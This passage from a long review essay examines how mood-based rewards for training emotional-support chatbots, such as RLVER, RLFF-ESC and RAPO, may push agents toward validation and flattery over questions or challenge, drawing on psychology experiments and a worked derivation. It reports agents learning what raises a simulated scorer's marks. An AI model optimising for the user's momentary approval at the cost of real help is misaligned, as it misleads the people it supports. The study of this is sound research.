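Kim and colleagues turned these totals into DPO pairs, keeping a pair if the two replies' rewards differed by more than 0.5. The rewards for the validation and the question above differ by 1.0 over three messages, so the two replies would form a pair that trains the model not to ask. Such pairs were probably rare, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the candidate replies and seldom asks questions.

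A longer horizon does not require adding up every later score for every reply. Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues (2025), in *DialogXpert*, trained a small network to estimate Q(c, a), the total future reward from using strategy a after conversation c. Each update moves the estimate towards

s_t + γ · max_a Q(c_{t+1}, a),

the critic's score now plus the discounted value of the best strategy available next. When a suggestion earns a high score, its estimate rises first. Later updates raise the estimate for the turn before it, and eventually for the question that made the suggestion possible. The estimates had few turns to work with, however, because DialogXpert's test conversations lasted fewer than three turns on average.

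Rakib and colleagues call PPDPP myopic because its planner picks each strategy in one step without looking ahead. Such a planner can still be trained on later rewards, and *Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and Wang, 2025) describes PPDPP's training reward as cumulative.

*Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used a similar update before DialogXpert, with a reward only at the end of the conversation. One of its two tasks was mental health support. A language model read finished conversations and rewrote weak replies based on what had followed, and a second model simulated how the conversation would then have gone. Many off-the-shelf models were too agreeable in this second role, so the team fine-tuned one on the original conversations. They trained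 another on the quarter with the lowest rewards, to simulate less receptive people. Agreeableness matters for questions in particular, because asking about the problem first adds nothing to the reward if the simulated seeker welcomes every suggestion.

### One score at the end

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, let the simulated seeker produce the score. After each reply, a language model playing the seeker works out what the reply conveys, whether it fits what the character wants and how the character would react. It then changes a running emotion score, which goes from 0 to 100, by between −10 and +10 points. The reward is the final score divided by 100:

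R = e_final / 100, where e_final = e_start + d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N

and d_t is the change after reply t. (The sum holds as long as the score stays within its bounds.) Wang and colleagues also mention using the current score as a reward at intermediate steps, but in their experiments the final score serves as the reward for the whole dialogue.

A question can therefore be rewarded for a benefit that comes several turns later. If it lowers the score by 2 points now and lets a later reply gain 8 points more than it otherwise would, the final reward rises by 0.06. But conversations run for at most eight or ten turns, and no turn can add more than 10 points, so a question that leaves the score unchanged uses up a turn that could have added as much as 0.10 to the reward.

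The score also measures more than distress. The simulator's instructions define "emotion" as a mixture of feeling and participation, meaning how much the character enjoys and engages with the conversation. Each character also has one of eight hidden intentions, such as wanting attentive listening, sincere praise, or useful advice. In 184 of the 500 training scenarios, the character wants advice, a critical analysis of what went wrong, or an explanation of why other people acted as they did. For these characters, a suggestion or a different view of events can score better than comfort.

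The simulated seeker may hint at the intention but not reveal it, which gives the agent a reason to ask questions. That reason is weaker with the default simulator, which can respond well to general encouragement even when the reply misses the character's goal. Wang and colleagues built a harder version that rewards only replies addressing the goal and discloses less about the character's state.

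Yang and colleagues' system, RLFF-ESC, gives each reply its own simulated future. The agent writes four candidate replies to the same conversation, and language models play out what follows each one until a critic judges the issue resolved or the conversation reaches a limit of eight turns. If c is the critic's final score and N the number of turns taken, the reply's "future-oriented" reward is

R = ½ (c + 1/N).

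This can credit a question whose answer leads to a resolution, but it also rewards speed. Full resolution (c = 1) earns 0.75 after two turns but 0.56 after eight. A partial success with c = 0.6 after two turns earns 0.55, almost as much as the slower full resolution. Yang and colleagues then use a threshold to convert each reward to a yes-or-no label, which discards speed differences unless they push a reply across the threshold. They train a small classifier to predict the label from the conversation and the reply. GRPO maximises the classifier's prediction, along with a smaller reward for using the right format.

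The critic's scale has seven levels, from −1 to 1, instead of four. The critic is told to judge whether the patient's issue has been solved, but all seven permitted answers describe how the patient feels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". This removes the only answer in the four-level version that was about the problem. A suggestion can get the top score only if it makes the simulated seeker express a better mood.

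The value of a question also depends on which model continues the conversation. In RLFF-ESC's simulations, a Qwen model that has not yet had this training plays the supporter in those later turns. If that model ignores the seeker's answer and offers generic comfort, the question appears useless, even though a better supporter could have used the answer well. RLVER avoids part of this problem because the agent in training writes all the replies, so questions can gain value as it gets better at using the answers.

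### Training only on pivotal turns

Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Listening to the Echo*, start from the complaint that generic sympathy can earn top marks from a scorer while leaving the person disengaged. They also point out that one low score can hide quite different failures, such as giving advice too early or dismissing someone's feelings. Their method, RAPO, first has GPT-4o read each complete conversation and mark which turns changed its course:

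I_j = 1 if supporter turn j meaningfully affected the seeker's emotions or the direction of the conversation, and 0 otherwise.

Training uses only the turns with I_j = 1. At each one, the agent writes a group of new replies, and a simulator produces one seeker reaction to each. A reward model then ranks the group together and writes a critique of each reply. GRPO trains on the ranking, and a second training objective uses the critique of the worst reply to teach the agent what to change.

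RAPO thus uses more of the conversation to select turns than to score new replies. GPT-4o can identify an early question in an ESConv conversation that led to a breakthrough near the end, and mark that turn as pivotal. But when the agent writes a new question at the same point, the reward model is given only the seeker's next message. It may rank the question highly because the seeker has opened up, which a mood score alone could not do, but it still has to predict whether the disclosure will lead to progress.

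The evidence for the selection step is modest. Ye and colleagues compared fine-tuning on all turns with fine-tuning on only the selected ones, and measured support quality in simulated conversations on a five-point scale. With selection, the overall score rose from 1.58 to 1.72 for one Qwen model, from 1.54 to 1.72 for another and from 1.66 to 1.69 for a Llama model. They don't report how many of the discarded turns were validation, so the results don't show whether selection shifts the strategy mix.

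The rewards treat a delayed benefit very differently. The last column of the table shows the case where a question does not improve the seeker's mood until their fourth message after it.

| Reward | Source of the score | Latest mood that counts | Credit for the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in self-rating | The seeker | End of conversation | Yes, shared with every reply |
| SUPPORTER | Text classifier | Next recorded message | No |
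| Critic's verdict on one turn | Language model | Next message | No |
| Look-ahead with h = 3 | Language model | Third message | No |
| DialogXpert | Language model | End of conversation | Yes, discounted |
| RLVER | Simulated seeker | End of conversation | Yes, shared with every reply |
| RLFF-ESC | Language model | End of simulated future | Yes, less if it adds turns |
| RAPO | Language model | Next message | Only if the ranking anticipates it |

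### Sharing one score among many replies

Scoring a conversation only at its end captures delayed benefits but makes it harder to tell which reply produced them. Suppose a conversation has eight replies that contribute equally and independently to the variation in the final score. Each reply's contribution then correlates with that score at only 1/√8, or about 0.35. If the seeker cheers up after one well-chosen question, six reassuring replies and one good suggestion, RLVER's reward makes all eight replies more probable. Over many conversations, the undeserved credit for unhelpful replies should average out, but this takes longer for strategies the agent rarely tries, which often include questions.

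Kim and colleagues had a version of this problem when they trained a model to write supportive Reddit comments. For single exchanges, a judge found the fine-tuned model's comments closer to the real ones than the original Llama model's in 520 or 632 of 1,000 comparisons, depending on the order of the options. For longer threads, the fine-tuned model won only 366 or 451. Kim and colleagues suggest that when a poster ends a long thread on a positive note, it is unclear which earlier comment helped, and they used the single-exchange model. Short horizons are partly a practical choice, because they give a cleaner training signal.

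### Benefits after the conversation

None of these rewards measures anything that happens after the conversation ends. RLFF-ESC is designed for "enduring" emotional impact, but it simulates only a few more turns of the same chat. In one of Yang and colleagues' sample conversations, a seeker has slept badly for several nights because of work stress. The agent suggests setting aside time each day to reflect, and the seeker finds the idea reassuring. The critic gives a score of 0.8, and the goal counts as completed before another night has passed.

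Measuring distress only up to the end of the chat most penalizes replies that ask something of the seeker. Suggesting that she speak to the manager may make her anxious tonight but relieved next week, after they have talked. Challenging her by saying that the manager "may have been panicking about the deadline" may annoy her now but save a working relationship later. If she ends the chat anxious or annoyed, the reward includes that distress but not any later benefit.

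## Why a short-term mood reward could favour validation

The worry that mood rewards with a short horizon favour validation depends on four claims:

1. Validation lifts a seeker's mood quickly.
2. Questions, reframing and challenge often help later, or lower mood before they help.
3. The reward reads the seeker's mood before the later benefit arrives.
4. Training moves probability towards the replies that scored higher.

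Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar but broader argument about assistants trained on human preferences. Raters judge replies within a single session, so training reinforces whatever feels supportive in the moment, which is often agreement and validation. Benefits that take days or weeks to appear are hard to measure and harder to trace to one reply, so they barely influence training. The paper doesn't test this argument experimentally, however, and the argument concerns people's approval more than their measured mood. Experiments on human listeners suggest that the difference between approval and mood matters.

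### Validation and immediate relief

*Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012) reports the most direct test of whether validation lifts mood quickly. Eighty-nine psychology students each brought a friend, partner or sibling to the laboratory. Each companion watched a nine-and-a-half-minute film about child prostitution, cruelty to livestock and Nazi concentration camps, then talked about it with the student for five to ten minutes.

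Nils and Rimé had told some students to listen warmly, showing empathy, understanding and sympathy, and others to stay emotionally neutral. Within each group, about half also offered a positive view of the film, for instance that the footage had helped to close the cattle markets it showed. The rest gave no opinion. Two days later, 81 of the companions came back, watched the film and rated their feelings again. The table shows how upset they were, from 1 to 10, and how much they thought the conversation had helped, from 1 to 7.

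| Listener | Upset right after talking | Upset two days later | Felt benefit two days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, with reframing | 6.50 | 6.09 | 4.62 |
| Warm, no opinion | 7.55 | 7.15 | 4.47 |
| Neutral, with reframing | 5.82 | 5.30 | 4.23 |
| Neutral, no opinion | 6.65 | 7.02 | 3.70 |

People with a warm listener were more upset right after the conversation than people with a neutral one (averaging 7.01 against 6.23), but two days later the difference was no longer significant. The paper's abstract nonetheless lists temporary distress reduction among the benefits of sharing emotions, and links warm listening to "an impression of feeling better". The evidence for that impression comes from other measures. Right after talking, people with warm listeners felt closer to them and less lonely. Two days later they rated the conversation as somewhat more beneficial (4.51 against 3.96), though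 this difference was not statistically significant.

A neutral listener left people calmer than a warm one did. The warm listener may still have calmed people a little, but there is no way to tell because participants didn't rate how upset they were between the film and the conversation.

Batenburg and Das (2014), in *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, reached a similar result with written messages. Their 115 participants, mostly undergraduates, spent 15 minutes writing about the most stressful event currently affecting them. Some concentrated on their emotions and others on the event's consequences and what they might gain from it. Each then received no reply or one of two short standard messages, supposedly from another participant. One message offered comfort ("I understand how it must have felt"), and the other praised how the writer had coped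 and pointed to lessons for the future.

Among those who had written about their emotions, the forward-looking message reduced distress, while the comforting one did no better than sending no message. Recipients still liked the comforting message. Neither message affected the distress of the other group. A standard message can't respond to what someone has written, so this result probably understates how much a tailored validating reply could help.

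Longer follow-ups show the same gap between feeling helped and recovering. Zech and Rimé (2005) ran two experiments, reported in *Is talking about an emotional experience helpful?*. *Social Sharing of Emotion, Emotional Recovery, and Interpersonal Aspects* (Zech, Rimé and Nils, 2004) describes what appear to be the same experiments in more detail. In one, people talked for 20 minutes about the most upsetting event of their lives, focusing on either feelings or facts, or about something trivial. In the other, 278 psychology students each interviewed two volunteers who had not got over a recent bad experience. Depending on the condition, a volunteer talked about that experience, another emotional event or a trivial topic, or did not talk at all.

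The emotional impact of the events faded over time in every group, and talking about emotions gave no advantage at three days, seven days or two months. But people who had talked about emotions reported more benefit from the session. The interviewers were not told to validate, so these experiments test talking to an attentive person more than validation.

*Social Support in Context of Bar Exam Preparation* (2009) summarises a diary study by Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler (2000) in which acutely stressed people who noticed emotional support from their partner on one day tended to be more anxious and depressed the next. But after adjustment for the support people noticed, those whose partners said they had given support tended to feel better. Noticeable comfort may remind people of their trouble, or partners may comfort most noticeably when things are already getting worse. An agent's validation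 is always noticeable, because the seeker reads it on a screen.

Whether validation improves mood depends on which feelings the reward measures. Nils and Rimé cite earlier studies in which comforting responses increased positive feelings, while problem-solving responses reduced negative ones. On this evidence, validation would gain little advantage from a reward that tracked only negative emotion, and more from one that also measured how much the seeker enjoyed the conversation, as RLVER's does.

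### What people expect to help

However, training usually relies on simulated seekers played by language models. These models learn from human writing, so their reactions may reflect people's beliefs about comfort more than its actual effects. This is a conjecture, but people do hold such beliefs. In a survey reported by Zech and colleagues, 89% of 1,024 laypeople agreed that talking about an emotional experience brings relief.

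People also expect to dislike having their view of events changed. In *Sense or sensibility?*, Pauw, Sauter and colleagues (2018) asked participants to imagine an upsetting situation and rate four replies from a friend: comfort, reframing, comfort followed by reframing, and reframing followed by comfort. Participants rated reframing alone lowest in one study of 276 people and in another of 187. They rated it modestly lower than comfort alone, by 0.44 standard deviations in the first study and 0.31 in the second.

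The preference depended on the emotion. Participants who imagined anger or sadness disliked pure reframing, but those who imagined regret rated it about as highly as comfort. For worry, comfort alone did worse in the second study than any reply that included reframing. Some of the reframing was also clumsy. One reply about a friend's suicide began "At least you know that this is what she wanted". Participants only imagined receiving the replies, so their ratings show what they expected to like.

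In the experiments in *I hear you (not)* (2018), speakers who sought comfort talked more about their emotions, while speakers who sought a new perspective talked more about how they saw the situation. Listeners missed the difference and assumed that both groups mainly wanted comfort. A simulator with the same bias would score comfort highly even for a seeker who had come for advice. RLVER's developers reduced that risk by specifying each character's intention.

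What people wanted beforehand also affects how good AI support seems to them. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then assigned them to one or the other regardless of their choice. The AI and the strangers had the same instruction to be supportive and empathetic. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

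Among the 944 people in the main analysis, those who chose the AI and got it gave the highest ratings, scoring their partner's empathy 0.72 points higher than those who chose the AI but got a human. People who wanted a human and got the AI rated it no more empathetic than others rated their human partners. Yet a language model that graded the transcripts gave the AI similar empathy scores whether or not people had chosen it. A simulated seeker may therefore overstate how well people who prefer to talk to a human respond to an AI's validation, unless developers build that preference into the simulation.

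Shi and colleagues also analysed a 28-day trial in which 981 people were asked to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose an AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. Each standard deviation increase in how often ChatGPT validated a participant's feelings was associated with 1.98 times the odds of choosing an AI at the end. This is only a correlation, and people who were warming to the AI may have confided more and so received more validation. ChatGPT's rate of asking personal questions also predicted a later preference for AI, although its rate of inquiring into personal information did not.

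The outcomes here were ratings and preferences, so the findings link validation to approval. This is closer to Anderson and colleagues' argument than to a claim about distress.

### Reframing, questions and challenge

If the argument about delayed benefits is right, strategies other than validation should look worse immediately after a conversation than later. For reframing, the experiments mostly contradict this. Nils and Rimé found that reframing reduced upset immediately (6.17 with reframing, 7.10 without), and the gap was wider two days later (5.70 against 7.08). Batenburg and Das's forward-looking message also worked immediately. In an earlier film experiment that Nils and Rimé describe, some listeners validated what people said and others questioned their perspective. Only the people whose perspective was questioned recovered better than people who had not talked.

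Reframing brought relief that was both quick and lasting, so even a reward with a very short horizon should favour it. But reframing was unusually easy here because the film was not about the viewers' own lives and the listeners had real good news to offer. Nils and Rimé also told the reframing listeners to insist that the viewer's emotions were normal and legitimate, which is validation. Batenburg and Das's forward-looking message included praise, which counts as affirmation in ESConv's labels. Both experiments therefore show more about adding a new perspective to validation than about replacing validation with challenge.

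None of the listeners told people that they might be misjudging someone or had behaved badly themselves. That kind of challenge is the most likely to hurt at first, and there is the least evidence about it. Pauw and colleagues' results suggest that angry seekers, who are certain that somebody else is to blame, would react worst to it. The seeker whose manager criticised her may well be one of them. A mood reward could then discourage challenge most strongly in the conversations where another view of the events would be most useful.

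Timing matters too. Nils and Rimé point out that people usually share an emotion soon after the event, when they are not yet open to seeing it differently. They suggest that comfort may suit this early period and reframing a later one. A user who tells a chatbot about a quarrel ten minutes after it happened may respond less warmly to reframing than the laboratory results imply.

The case for a delayed benefit is stronger for questions, though indirect. In *When Should Advice Be Given?*, Feng (2014) had 572 American and 540 Chinese students read a conversation in which a friend advised them about a failed exam or an underpaid job. The advice was equally good in every version, but the versions differed in whether the friend also offered emotional support, or asked about and analysed the problem, and in whether this came before or after the advice.

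On a seven-point scale, students' intention to follow the advice averaged 5.28 when the friend asked about the problem before giving it, 4.96 when the friend asked afterwards and 4.82 when the friend never asked. Feng kept the advice the same in each case, so the asking itself made it more persuasive. In a real conversation, the answers could also improve the advice. The differences were small and the students were only imagining the conversation, but a next-turn mood score would miss this benefit.

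### Benefits within and after the conversation

The argument is considerably weaker if the reward is based on the seeker's final mood, because a question that helps later in the conversation can then receive credit. The benefits of reframing in the laboratory also appeared within minutes. For questioning and reframing, replacing a next-turn score with a final one could remove much of the bias towards validation.

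Scoring the user's mood only at the end of the chat would not remove all of the bias toward validation, because the score would still miss whatever happens afterwards. Since it measures mood at a single moment, an agent could also learn to ask questions and challenge the user early, then save its warmest validation for the last few turns. This would change the order of its strategies more than the overall mix.

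### From scores to probabilities

Reinforcement learning is designed to make higher-scoring replies more probable. The size of the change depends partly on the penalty for departing from the starting model, and in a simple case the final probabilities can be calculated exactly.

Take one point in a conversation. Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of giving reply y, π(y) the new probability, and R(y) the return, meaning the total reward the reply earns over the horizon. With the usual penalty, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, training maximises

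Σ_y π(y)·R(y) − β Σ_y π(y)·log[ π(y)/π₀(y) ].

The first part is the average return. The second part grows as the new probabilities move away from the old ones, and β sets how much that costs. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, add the term λ(1 − Σ_y π(y)) and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

R(y) − β·log[ π(y)/π₀(y) ] − β − λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y)·exp(R(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π₀(y)·exp(R(y)/β).

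The new probability is thus proportional to the old probability times exp(return/β), and Z makes the total come to 1. For any two replies a and b,

π(a)/π(b) = [ π₀(a)/π₀(b) ]·exp( (R(a) − R(b))/β ),

so only the difference between their returns matters. Adding ten points to every reply would change nothing. The DPO loss uses the same relation in reverse, reading the difference in return from how far the two probabilities have moved.

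An invented example shows how the horizon can affect the mix of strategies. An agent starts with 40% validation, 30% questions and 30% suggestions, and β is 5. The third column gives the mood points that each strategy earns in the seeker's next three messages. A one-turn return counts only the first of these numbers, and a three-turn return adds all three.

| Strategy | Starting share | Mood points by message | One-turn return | Share after one-turn training | Three-turn return | Share after three-turn training |
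|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 40% | 6, 1, 0 | 6 | 59% | 7 | 33% |
| Question | 30% | 1, 3, 5 | 1 | 16% | 9 | 37% |
| Suggestion | 30% | 3, 3, 2 | 3 | 24% | 8 | 30% |

With the one-turn return, the weight for validation is 0.4 × exp(6/5), or 1.33. Questions get 0.37 and suggestions 0.55, so validation has 59% of the total weight of 2.24. The one-turn shares add up to 99% because of rounding. Questions lose almost half their share even though every question improved the seeker's mood, because validation improved it more. With the three-turn return, questions become the most common strategy, even though the people and the replies are the same.

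The penalty can hide or exaggerate the bias. With β at 20, the one-turn return produces 45% validation, 26% questions and 29% suggestions, a shift that an evaluator might dismiss as noise. With β at 1, validation rises to 96% and questions fall to about 0.5%. Two teams using the same reward but different values of β could therefore report very different shifts.

The result also depends on the starting mix. Suppose the agent begins with 57% validation, 3% questions and 40% suggestions, which is closer to what untrained chat models do. The three-turn return still favours questions, but with β at 5 their share rises only to 4%. So an agent that rarely asks questions after training may still have been trained on a reward that favoured them.

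Real training departs from this formula because it often stops before reaching the optimum and because GRPO rescales returns within each group, so the same β can allow a larger or smaller shift. The formula also applies separately to each point in a conversation, so an agent can learn to ask questions early and make suggestions later.

Training also acts on individual replies rather than on whole strategies. Suppose half the suggestions earn 6 points in one turn and the other half earn nothing. Their average return is still 3, but suggestions end with 28% of the mix instead of 24%, because training makes the good ones more common. A strategy whose quality varies a lot can therefore keep a larger share of the mix than its average score implies.

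### Quick relief from suggestions

The formula favours any strategy that brings quick relief, not just validation, and suggestions sometimes bring it too. The problem-solving responses in the studies that Nils and Rimé cite reduced negative feelings, and in ESConv, seekers' distress was lower after suggestions slightly more often than after affirmation. If suggestions in the example also earned 6 points in one turn, the mix would become 49% validation, 14% questions and 37% suggestions, and only questions would lose share.

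A next-turn reward seems more likely to reduce questioning than to cause a general shift towards validation. A seeker may feel better on hearing a plausible plan, whether or not the plan later works. A question offers neither comfort nor a plan, so it is the least likely to improve the seeker's mood by the next message.

### Matching support to the problem

Another objection is that no strategy has a fixed effect on mood. According to the optimal matching hypothesis of Cutrona and Russell (1990), different stressors call for different kinds of support. The National Cancer Institute's *Social Support* gives the strong form of this hypothesis, that support should improve coping only to the extent that its type matches the demands of the stressor.

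*Stressors Disclosed on Reddit by Caregivers of Older Adults* describes the two kinds of support in this theory. Action-facilitating support, such as advice or practical help, can remove the source of stress. Nurturant support, such as empathy, praise or a sense of belonging, helps people bear it. Broadly, people need action-facilitating support for problems they can change and nurturant support for losses that nobody can undo.

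If matching works, an agent could learn from a mood reward to tell these cases apart. Suppose half the seekers are bereaved, with the one-turn returns from the example (6 for validation, 1 for a question and 3 for a suggestion). The other half have a problem they can fix, and for them validation earns 3 and a suggestion earns 6. From the same starting mix, the agent would end up validating the bereaved 59% of the time and the others 35% of the time, and it would give the others suggestions 48% of the time. Its overall mix would be 47% validation, 17% questions and 36% suggestions, though this would change with a different set of seekers. Most of the rise in validation would come from the bereaved, for whom it may be appropriate.

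Questions do badly for both groups in this example only because the agent already knows which kind of seeker it has. When it doesn't know, it finds out by asking, and the benefit comes when its next reply fits the seeker. A reward with a longer horizon could therefore credit questions for helping the agent match its replies to the seeker.

Batenburg and Das note that some studies of matching found the predicted effects and others did not. Their own experiment tested a related idea, that a reply should match the way someone discloses a problem. Under this idea, comfort would suit people who had written about their emotions, but those people benefited from the forward-looking message instead. Someone's apparent need for comfort is thus an unreliable guide to what will reduce their distress, which is a reason to measure the effect of a reply.

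### Comfort that prepares for advice

Extra validation need not displace questioning or problem-solving, because early comfort may make later advice more acceptable. In Feng's experiment, intention to follow a friend's advice averaged 5.31 when the friend gave emotional support before the advice, 4.93 when the support came afterwards and 4.81 when there was none. The best results came when the friend comforted first, then asked about the problem, then advised. This order averaged 6.11, compared with 5.64 when the friend asked before comforting. The pattern held for both American and Chinese students.

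Real conversations offer some support for this. In *The influence of emotional support quality on advice evaluation*, 228 people discussed a current problem with a friend. Those who received better emotional support during the conversation responded better to the advice, apparently because it seemed more polite and its content more convincing. Friends who comfort well may also advise well, so this is weaker evidence of cause than Feng's experiment with random assignment.

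An agent would be following Feng's sequence if it learned to validate in its first few turns and then asked questions and gave advice as often as before. Validation would make up a larger share of its labels, but the seeker might be more likely to act on its advice. That possible benefit would be lost if the agent kept validating because each comforting turn scored well, and the conversation ended before it gave any advice.

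## The measured shift in agents trained on simulated emotion scores

The most detailed evidence so far on how a mood reward changes the strategy mix comes from RLVER, a Tencent system that uses the simulated seeker's final emotion score as the agent's reward. Wang and colleagues labelled the strategies in the agent's replies throughout training, so their results show how the mix changed over time. Validation rose a great deal. The change in suggestions is less clear, and the published counts don't include questions.

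RLVER is also a fairly demanding test of the argument, because its reward can credit a question or a new perspective that helps a few turns later. If validation becomes dominant even under this reward, a short reward horizon cannot be the only cause.

### One small model, trained four ways

Wang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with seven billion parameters and no special training in emotional support. They trained it on 500 machine-written scenarios and tested it on another 100. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, played the seekers and scored their emotions. Training conversations ran for eight turns but could end sooner if the seeker's emotion score fell to zero.

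The four main agents differed in their training algorithm (PPO or GRPO) and in whether they wrote out their reasoning about how to respond before each reply. The reasoning agents received no reward if they skipped this step. All four had prompts that described a chat with a friend, with the goal of improving the friend's mood or bringing the two closer. The prompt for the agents without reasoning also asked for brief, colloquial replies, so comparisons between the two kinds don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

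The table gives each agent's average final emotion score on the 100 test scenarios, along with the share of conversations that ended at the top of the scale and the share that ended below 10.

| Agent | Average score | Ended at the top | Ended below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% |
| PPO, no reasoning | 61.7 | 24% | 23% |
| PPO, with reasoning | 79.2 | 42% | 9% |
| GRPO, no reasoning | 68.3 | 26% | 10% |
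| GRPO, with reasoning | 72.0 | 34% | 10% |

The best agent came close to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 82.4 and was then the top model on this benchmark. The agent's mathematics score fell only slightly, from 77.8 before training to 76.6 after, so it changed its conversational style without a general loss of ability.

### How far the scores can be trusted

The test seekers were new characters, but DeepSeek-V3 played them under the same instructions as in training, so part of the gain could come from learning what raises that model's scores in particular. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with three other models playing the seekers. RLVER scored 46.5, 53.1 and 65.0, compared with 9.1, 7.6 and 31.9 for the untrained model. All three gains are smaller than the original one but still large.

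On EQ-Bench 3, which tests emotional intelligence through role-play and the analysis of transcripts, RLVER barely improved on the untrained model. The score rose from 42.5 to 44.2 with one judge and from 43.4 to 44.0 with another, and did not rise with the third. Training made the agent much better at lifting the mood of simulated seekers, but there was little sign of a broader skill.

*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced the simulator and compared it with human judgment. Four people judged whether the seeker's emotion score should go up or down at 100 points in conversations. The simulator agreed with them 85.3% of the time on average, more than they agreed with one another (78.5%). This is good evidence that the direction of the changes is sensible, but the annotators did not judge the size of the changes, which also affects the reward. They were also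 predicting how a character ought to feel, based on the same description the simulator had, and people's predictions about the effects of comfort aren't always right.

Zhang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.82 between a model's average emotion score and its score on a standard questionnaire about the quality of a helping relationship. DeepSeek-V3, rather than a client, filled in the questionnaire based on the simulated seeker's written thoughts. It had also written those thoughts, so the correlation mainly shows that the simulator is consistent with itself.

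### Which strategies rose

Wang and colleagues tracked the mix of strategies by having DeepSeek-V3 list every strategy in each reply, then grouped the results under five headings. The last column of the table summarises what they report for each.

| Group | What it covers | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | Praising the seeker's qualities, positive thoughts or actions | Rose markedly |
| Deep empathy | Restating the problem with empathy, responding to an unspoken intention, sharing the seeker's view or telling a similar story | Rose from 0.8 to 6.53 with PPO and reasoning, and ended at 2.1 with PPO alone |
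| Emotional venting | Offering to listen, or helping the seeker let off steam | Rose, sharply at times with GRPO |
| Advice | Advice specific to the seeker's situation | Stayed below 1.1 in every run |
| Problem analysis | Analysing what lies behind the problem | Stayed low |

Praise and deep empathy are mostly validation and affirmation, so the shift fits the worry that mood rewards favor validation. Its size varied a lot with the set-up. Deep empathy rose about eightfold in the PPO agent with reasoning, while the agents without reasoning tended to lose some of their gains in key strategies late in training. Both kinds of agent had the same reward, so the reward alone did not determine the final mix.

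"Deep empathy" also includes replies that go beyond validation. One of its four subtypes is self-disclosure that agrees with the seeker's view, for which the labelling instructions give the example, "If it were me, I would probably explode on the spot!" Another example, under venting, calls what happened to the seeker malicious, which endorses the seeker's account of someone else's motives. The published curves combine such replies with ordinary validation, so readers cannot tell how much each contributed to the rise.

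### What a frequency of 6.53 could mean

Wang and colleagues say they report the proportion of turns in which each strategy appears, but a proportion cannot exceed 1, so the figure of 6.53 must be something else.

Each conversation may have had eight turns. If so, deep empathy would have gone from 10% of turns to 82%, which is close to saturation. Advice, at less than 1.1 per conversation, would appear in at most 14% of turns. That limit is close to the 14.5% that Gong and colleagues found for suggestions in ESConv, so "rare" advice could still be about as common as among human peers.

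The figures could also be percentages, but then even the final agent showed deep empathy in only about one turn in 15, which is hard to reconcile with the judge model's classification of its style as strongly empathetic. Or they could be counts of labels, so that one reply might add several to the total, since deep empathy has four subtypes. The eightfold rise holds whichever unit is right, but any comparison with human supporters, or any claim that advice became too rare, depends on the unit.

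If the figures are counts, longer replies could raise them by making room for more strategies. The PPO agent with reasoning began writing longer replies only after its emotion scores had risen, so length is unlikely to explain the start of the shift, though it may have inflated the later counts.

### The missing questions and general advice

None of the five groups covers questions, even though the labelling instructions that Wang and colleagues print for a related analysis of style include questioning as one of seven main categories. Its five subtypes are questions about what happened, how the seeker feels, what solutions they have tried, and what they think of a proposal, and questions meant to make them think. The example of the last subtype is an invitation to imagine how the seeker would view someone if the two had not quarrelled, which is a gentle form of challenge. The labels needed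 to test whether a mood reward reduces questioning may already exist, but the published curves don't include them.

The curves also leave out much of what people would normally call advice. Under the same instructions, the "advice" group contains only suggestions tailored to the seeker, while general suggestions, tips for calming down, recommendations to see a counsellor and factual information each have their own label. If an untrained chat model gave every worried student the same list of study tips, hardly any of that would be counted as advice.

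The strategy counts show that validation rose, but not that it replaced another strategy. Tailored advice was uncommon at the start and stayed uncommon. General advice may well have fallen sharply during training, and questions may have fallen, held steady or risen.

The labels also need some caution. DeepSeek-V3 simulated the seekers, scored their emotions and labelled the agent's strategies. Wang and colleagues report no comparison of its labels with human ones. If DeepSeek-V3 tends to apply the deep empathy label to the same kinds of replies it scores highly, training would make both those replies and the label more common.

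### From solutions to empathy

The evidence that empathy displaced solutions comes from a separate measure of style. Wang and colleagues placed each version of the agent on a scale from −5, for an agent that puts practical solutions first, to +5, for one that puts emotional validation first. The untrained model started at −4.50, near the solution end. All four agents moved a long way towards empathy, and the two with reasoning reached +4.08 and +3.92. (The paper gives the starting point as a pair of coordinates, and the empathy value could be the other one, −3.33. The shift would still exceed seven points.)

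A change that large probably reflects something a reader would notice. But the scale puts comfort and solutions at opposite ends, so it can't show an agent offering more of both. The positions also depend on the strategy counts, because a language model assigned each one after reading a table of how often the agent used each strategy, along with a summary of the agent's strengths and weaknesses. If the counts are wrong, the positions probably are too.

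Huang and colleagues found a different mix of strategies in the trained agent. They applied an automatic annotator with ten strategies, including questioning, to RLVER's replies on another benchmark of simulated conversations. They found that RLVER relied particularly on advice, validation and offers of assistance, and did not single out questioning. They give no figures for the untrained model, so advice may still have fallen from an even higher level. But their finding conflicts with the idea that the agent had nearly stopped giving advice. The most likely explanation is that their advice label includes general suggestions, although the seekers and the benchmark were different too.

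Unlike Wang and colleagues, Huang and colleagues also kept RLVER's training procedure but replaced its reward with one that scores each reply against criteria that change with the state of the conversation. The resulting agent used less paraphrasing and advice than RLVER and more reappraisal, meaning help with seeing the situation differently. This is fairly direct evidence that the choice of reward affects the mix. The drop in advice also counts against the simple version of the worry, in which emotion scores suppress advice and a better reward would bring it back.

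### Whether advice became more effective

Wang and colleagues also measured what happened to the seeker's mood when the agent used each strategy. They define a strategy's contribution as

SC = (1/N) · Σ_{i=1}^{N} EmoChange(s_i),

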